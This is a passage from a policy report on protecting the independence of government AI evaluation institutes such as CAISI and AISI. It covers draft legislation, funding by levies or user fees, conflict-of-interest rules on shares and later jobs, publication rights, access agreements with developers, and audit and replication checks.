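The law can be short. It should create the institute, require it to test models and report on them, protect its head, and specify who decides on publication. It should leave out test methods, because Parliament or Congress could not amend them quickly enough. The main drawback of legislating is the time it takes, and it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. A founder who cannot wait can start the institute by ministerial order and publish the same rules as a charter. A later minister could revoke the charter,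 but would have to do so publicly.

Congress has several bills that would put CAISI into law. The furthest advanced is H.R. 9363, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) sets out in a draft of 16 June. The committee later amended it, so some details may have changed. The draft has several useful protections:

- The director must have a place in any White House process on AI policy between agencies, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI was on the edge of the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, so this could help a good deal.
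- The director, not the commerce secretary, decides whether to publish an evaluation.
- The secretary can hire up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary rules and pay them as much as the vice president. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call.

Other parts of the draft are weak. The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the secretary can try to stop a report by threatening to fire the director. The draft also requires the institute to get a developer's consent before publishing any information the developer provides. This is reasonable for trade secrets, but a developer could argue that test results from an unreleased model are information it provided, which would give it a veto over the report. Congress could fix this by stating that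 the institute's own findings are not developer information.

The whole section would expire five years after enactment. Congress could update the law when renewing it, but developers could use the deadline to lobby for a weaker one.

Transformer described the bill as calling for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Under the June draft, the secretary "may", but is not required to, study whether to move the centre to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency within the department. The options do not include moving it to a different department. The study would also cover the centre's powers and funding.

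Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no further action after that vote. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it in the next few weeks.

The alternatives are no closer to becoming law. Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February, MeriTalk reported. The bill would also establish CAISI in law. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. The commerce secretary would choose the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework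 that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

### Where the institute should sit

| Home | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Findings reach ministers quickly | The same ministers may be courting the developers |
| Standards agency | Experience of careful measurement | Distance from decisions; reliance on industry's goodwill |
| Security service | Secure computers, cleared staff, intelligence | Little publication; neglect of risks outside security |
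| Separate public body | Its own head, budget and publication rules | Higher overheads; ministers may ignore it |

Being part of a ministry has given AISI influence within the British government, but its planned move into a department for business and trade shows that this arrangement can also endanger its independence.

Being housed in a standards agency, which seems safer, did not protect CAISI, because that agency, NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department. Besides evaluating AI, CAISI is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, according to NIST. An evaluator should not also have to argue for the companies it evaluates.

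Some members of Congress have considered the departments of Energy, War and State as homes for CAISI. Energy has supercomputers and national security experts, but an institute can borrow both without moving. NIST's Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, which CAISI leads, already had participants from more than ten agencies in May 2026. A security service would be the worst permanent home for an institute that is supposed to inform the public. The National Security Agency already keeps its threshold for covered models secret, and that secrecy would probably extend to ordinary test results.

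A separate public body looks like the best form for an institute large enough to run its own administration. It could use a security service's buildings for classified tests and answer to the legislature for everything else. An institute of 30 people would spend too much of its budget on its own payroll, legal and security teams if it were separate. It could instead start inside a technical agency outside the trade ministry, with its own statute and head, and separate later.

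### A fixed term for the head

A fixed term makes it harder to replace an institute's head after an awkward finding. CAISI lost one director after four days and the next after three months, so neither had time to build independence. A suitable clause would set a single five-year term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or inability to do the job, with written reasons to the legislature. The term should be single because a head hoping for reappointment has a reason to please the minister.

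A fixed term gives an institute's head little protection unless the law also limits dismissal. The director of the FBI serves a ten-year term, yet presidents have dismissed at least two early. American courts have also restricted Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so in the United States the requirement to publish reasons may be the part that courts would uphold. A drawback of protected terms is that an institute may be stuck with a mediocre head in a field where five years is a long time. An outside board could review the head's performance halfway through the term and recommend an early departure, which would keep that decision away from the minister whose policies the institute's findings affect.

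### Who should pay

Annual budgets let a government punish an institute without giving a reason. Funding for at least three years removes some of that power, especially if it covers a stated minimum number of staff and the government can increase it but not cut it. Congress rarely makes such commitments. H.R. 9363 would authorise funding until 2032, but Congress would still set the actual amount each year. Multi-year funding can fix the budget too low, so the law should let an institute ask for more when the cost of testing rises.

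Funding evaluation institutes with industry money is tempting because developers have plenty of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before companies can sell them, has the longest experience with a similar arrangement. Drug companies have paid it user fees since 1992. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* reports that these fees made up over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal year 2025. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an older count by the news organisation ProPublica, in which industry's share of the FDA's review budgets for branded and generic drugs rose from 27% in 1993 to 75% in 2017.

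The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates privately with the industry, and the two sides agree on a "commitment letter" that sets out how the agency will use the money. Since 2003 the FDA has also had to meet patients, consumer groups and researchers during the negotiations, but they don't take part in the bargaining.

Reviews became faster under this system. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that new drugs also need fewer rounds of review and that the FDA and the industry now cooperate more. One recent commitment letter provided for earlier contact between companies and reviewers and over 200 new staff in the centres that review products. Speed alone is not evidence of capture, because patients benefit when a good drug arrives sooner.

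There is some evidence of harm, but it is less direct. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023* cites earlier research suggesting that repeated negotiation has increased the industry's influence, and that the FDA now uses accelerated approval more widely and accepts weaker clinical data. This doesn't show that a fee changed the decision on any particular drug. Other causes, such as pressure from patients and Congress, could also have lowered the standards. The more convincing worry is that companies help write the agency's targets, which reward speed.

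| Source of money | Who can use it as pressure | How it could distort testing |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Ministers and legislators | Cuts after an unwelcome report |
| Levy on all large developers, at a rate set by law | Developers, whenever the law comes up for renewal | Pressure on the institute's general priorities |
| Fee for each test | The developer under test | Quick, friendly service to keep the customer |

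A levy would work differently in AI than in medicine because AI has so few developers. If six companies split AISI's £66m annual budget equally, each would pay £11m. That is a small sum for companies of their size, but AISI would lose a sixth of its budget if one of them left the British market. The Treasury should collect any levy and pay the institute a fixed amount regardless of what the levy raises, so that the institute never has to negotiate over funding with the companies it tests.

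Charging developers directly is the worst way to fund an institute if they can refuse testing, because the institute could lose a customer each time it reports an unwelcome result. For compulsory audits by private firms, a fixed fee can work if it is paid through a central pool, as in Gujarat.

### Conflicts of interest and the recruit with shares

Someone who owns shares in an AI developer gains when its models do well. Suppose a recruit to an evaluation institute earns £100,000 a year and holds £500,000 of these shares. A finding that lowers the share price by 10% would cost the recruit £50,000, or half a year's pay.

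Keeping a recruit who owns shares in an AI company away from that company's models doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Only a few companies compete at the frontier, so a bad report on one can make the others more valuable. The recruit would also have a stake in every comparison between them. A blind trust, in which a manager makes the investment decisions without telling the owner, has the same problem until the manager sells the original shares, because the owner still knows what went into it.

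Selling investments in AI developers is a cleaner safeguard. In 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British taskforce that preceded AISI. He sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, so he no longer stood to gain or lose from AISI's findings about the company. The sale couldn't remove any goodwill he felt towards people he had backed, and selling can't undo decisions a recruit has already made.

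An institute could handle the next such recruit in this order:

1. The candidate declares all shares, options, unpaid bonuses and loans connected with developers before receiving an offer, including those of a spouse. Broad index funds don't count, since almost everyone with a pension owns a little of the large technology companies.
2. Until the sale, the recruit does no work on the choice, running or reporting of any frontier test. Building general software is fine.
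3. The recruit sells within 90 days at a price that an independent valuer or an open sale has set, so that a developer can't reward a friendly official by overpaying.
4. The institute publishes the fact and date of the sale for senior staff. The amount can stay private.

The third step can fail when the developer is a private company, because its rules may let it block a sale of shares. The developer would then have some control over whom the institute can hire. The institute should ask for permission to sell before the recruit leaves their current job. If the company refuses, the recruit can give the shares away or do only work unrelated to test results.

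Someone who sells shares early gives up any later rise in the price, which can be a very high personal cost. Governments can at least spare them a sudden tax bill. American federal employees who have to sell to avoid a conflict of interest can apply for a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets such as diversified funds.

### Waiting before joining a developer

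Waiting periods before evaluators can join an AI developer discourage them from favouring a future employer. They also keep recent confidential information from rival companies. An evaluator may have seen one company's unreleased model and the institute's private test tasks. After six months, that knowledge would be less useful because models and tests go out of date quickly.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study in which 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs (27%) later worked or consulted for drug companies. That is common enough for a reviewer to keep the possibility in mind. But the study didn't measure whether these reviewers were more lenient, so the evidence that future jobs change decisions is better for patent examiners than for drug reviewers. Neither result shows how long staff should have to wait before taking an industry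 job.

A moderate rule would require evaluators to wait six months, and the head and team leaders to wait twelve, before joining a developer whose models they had tested in the past year. The institute should pay them during the wait, because an unpaid ban would favour people with savings and might not survive a court challenge. Staff should also report job talks with a developer as soon as the talks begin, and immediately stop testing its models. This second rule costs little and covers the weeks when staff are most tempted to favour the developer.

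A large institute can afford to pay departing staff to wait six months before joining a developer. If 50 of 100 technical staff left each year, half of them joined developers, and their average salary was £100,000, this would cost £1.25m a year, about 2% of AISI's budget. These departure figures are invented, and the true number is probably lower.

### A right to publish and a record of requests

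An institute needs to publish its evaluations by default. A suitable rule would require it to publish each finished evaluation within 90 days, unless its head certifies in writing that particular details would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The head would review every certificate after six months and publish the number still in force. Under this rule, the officials who reportedly stopped CAISI's reports in June 2026 would have had to justify each report they held back. H.R. 9363 is weaker because it permits publication but doesn't require it.

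Some developers may offer less access if they expect a public report. Security agencies may also object that scores that look harmless on their own can together be useful to an enemy. A short report that omits the dangerous details usually resolves both concerns.

Even when an institute has the right to publish its reports, readers can't tell whether someone had a report softened first. The institute should log every request from a developer or an official to change, delay or drop a finding, including requests made by phone, along with the reason given and the decision. Once a year it should publish how many requests it received from developers and from officials, and how many it accepted.

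METR's disclosures about its reviews of Anthropic show that a modest version of the log is practical. Keeping it takes perhaps an hour or two per report. The log could make engineers more guarded, so it should cover only requests about findings and publication, not ordinary technical conversation.

### An access agreement, clause by clause

The terms below are an illustration for a country where access is voluntary.

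| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Timing | The developer gives working access to the version it intends to release at least 15 working days before launch. |
| Scope | The institute chooses the tests within the listed risk areas. The developer supplies versions with and without safety filters, and does not keep the tasks or train on them. |
| Factual check | The developer has five working days to propose corrections to the draft, with evidence. The institute decides. |
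| Security redactions | The developer and one named security agency have ten working days to request removals. If they don't reply, the institute publishes. |
| Refusals | The institute may publish what access it requested, when, and what the developer refused. |

Kalkar and colleagues record the complaint that developers give outside evaluators too little time. The timing clause addresses this, but a company that brings its launch forward will still break the clause. The agreement should therefore let the institute state in its report how many days it had and which tests it had to leave out.

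Under the scope clause, a developer may object to a test only on the grounds that it would be illegal or could harm outsiders, not that it is unfair. If the developer changes the model after testing, it must describe the change, and the institute can repeat any tests the change might affect.

The factual check needs a narrow definition of a fact. A comment such as "The model had no internet access in these runs" counts as a correction. The institute should log comments such as "Readers may find this alarming" without changing the report. A developer that disagrees with the interpretation can write a reply of up to one page, which the institute publishes with the report.

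Rules on security redactions need the most careful drafting, because it can be hard to tell a dangerous disclosure from an embarrassing one. The institute's head decides whether to grant a developer's request for a redaction. The security agency can require a redaction for 90 days and can renew it only with written reasons. The institute marks each redaction in its report and states whether any conclusion depends on the missing material, as METR's better terms with Anthropic allowed. If H.R. 9363 became law in its June form, an American institute would also need a developer's consent to disclose anything the developer had provided, so it should obtain consent to publish its findings when it signs the agreement with the developer.

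Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Monday 1 March 2027. The institute gets access on 8 February and delivers its findings on 19 February. The factual check runs from 22 to 26 February, while the developer can still fix the model. The ten days for redactions also start on 22 February and end on 5 March. The institute can publish on 8 March, 17 days after testing ended. AISI took 18 days with its Zero Energy results, so the timetable is realistic.

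The clause on refusals gives the institute a way to respond when the other clauses fail. It should also cover refusals that a third party causes, as in September 2026, when the developers were responding to the White House. A final clause should require six months' notice to end the agreement, so that a company can't cancel it the week after an unfavorable report.

### Outside audit and replication

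An auditor checks whether the institute followed its own rules. The most useful test is to pick a few reports at random and compare the evaluators' first drafts with the published versions and the log of requests. An unexplained change in a conclusion is a warning sign. The legislature's audit office could do this with one or two specialists who have security clearance. H.R. 9363 would instead have the commerce secretary send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success. The report would be useful, but the department would be reporting on itself.

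An audit of documents can't detect a test that the staff ran badly or never ran. To detect these failures, a second body has to repeat some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This body could be an allied institute or a private evaluator that the legislature pays.

Small numbers make these checks less powerful than they were in Gujarat. Suppose an institute completes 20 evaluations a year and has softened four of them. If a second body repeats four at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the softened ones is

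1 − C(16,4) ÷ C(20,4) = 1 − 1,820 ÷ 4,845 ≈ 62%,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Repeating eight raises the chance to about 90%. If the institute softened only its most important report, four random repeats would find it just 20% of the time. The second body should therefore always repeat the one or two evaluations with the most at stake and choose the rest by lot.

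Repeating only the main test limits the staff time needed. If each repeat takes five evaluator-weeks, four take 20, or about 1% of the 1,760 evaluator-weeks in the earlier example of a large institute. The need for secrecy is a greater obstacle, because each repeat gives another team access to private tasks and perhaps to an unreleased model.

### Would strict rules drive away the experts?

Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. Public institutes already pay less than developers, so having to sell their shares and accept a one-year waiting period could deter the best candidates. An institute whose staff can't find a model's weaknesses would be useless, however independent they are.

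Hogarth's example shows that a well-connected investor may accept the cost, but it is weak evidence of how many others would, because people who decline such posts seldom announce it. If the rules put off one suitable candidate in five, an institute has to find 25% more suitable candidates to fill the same posts. That is a nuisance for a general software job but could be serious for a job that only ten people in the country can do.

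Of these safeguards, only the rules on shares and waiting periods restrict recruits. A statute, secure funding, publication, logs, audits and replication don't require them to give up anything, and some may make the job more attractive. A researcher who leaves a developer for public service probably wants to know that a minister can't suppress the results.

The Gujarat results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on finding people without ties to developers. The same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their readings. An institute with strong checks on its reports can therefore be more flexible about whom it hires.

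The strictest rules on personal conflicts of interest should apply to the head, team leaders and anyone who signs a finding. A software engineer who builds sandboxes could keep a small holding in an AI developer for a year, and a biologist who marks answers without knowing which model wrote them needs even fewer restrictions. When the only available expert has a serious conflict, the institute can ask that person for advice, disclose the conflict and have someone else make the decision.
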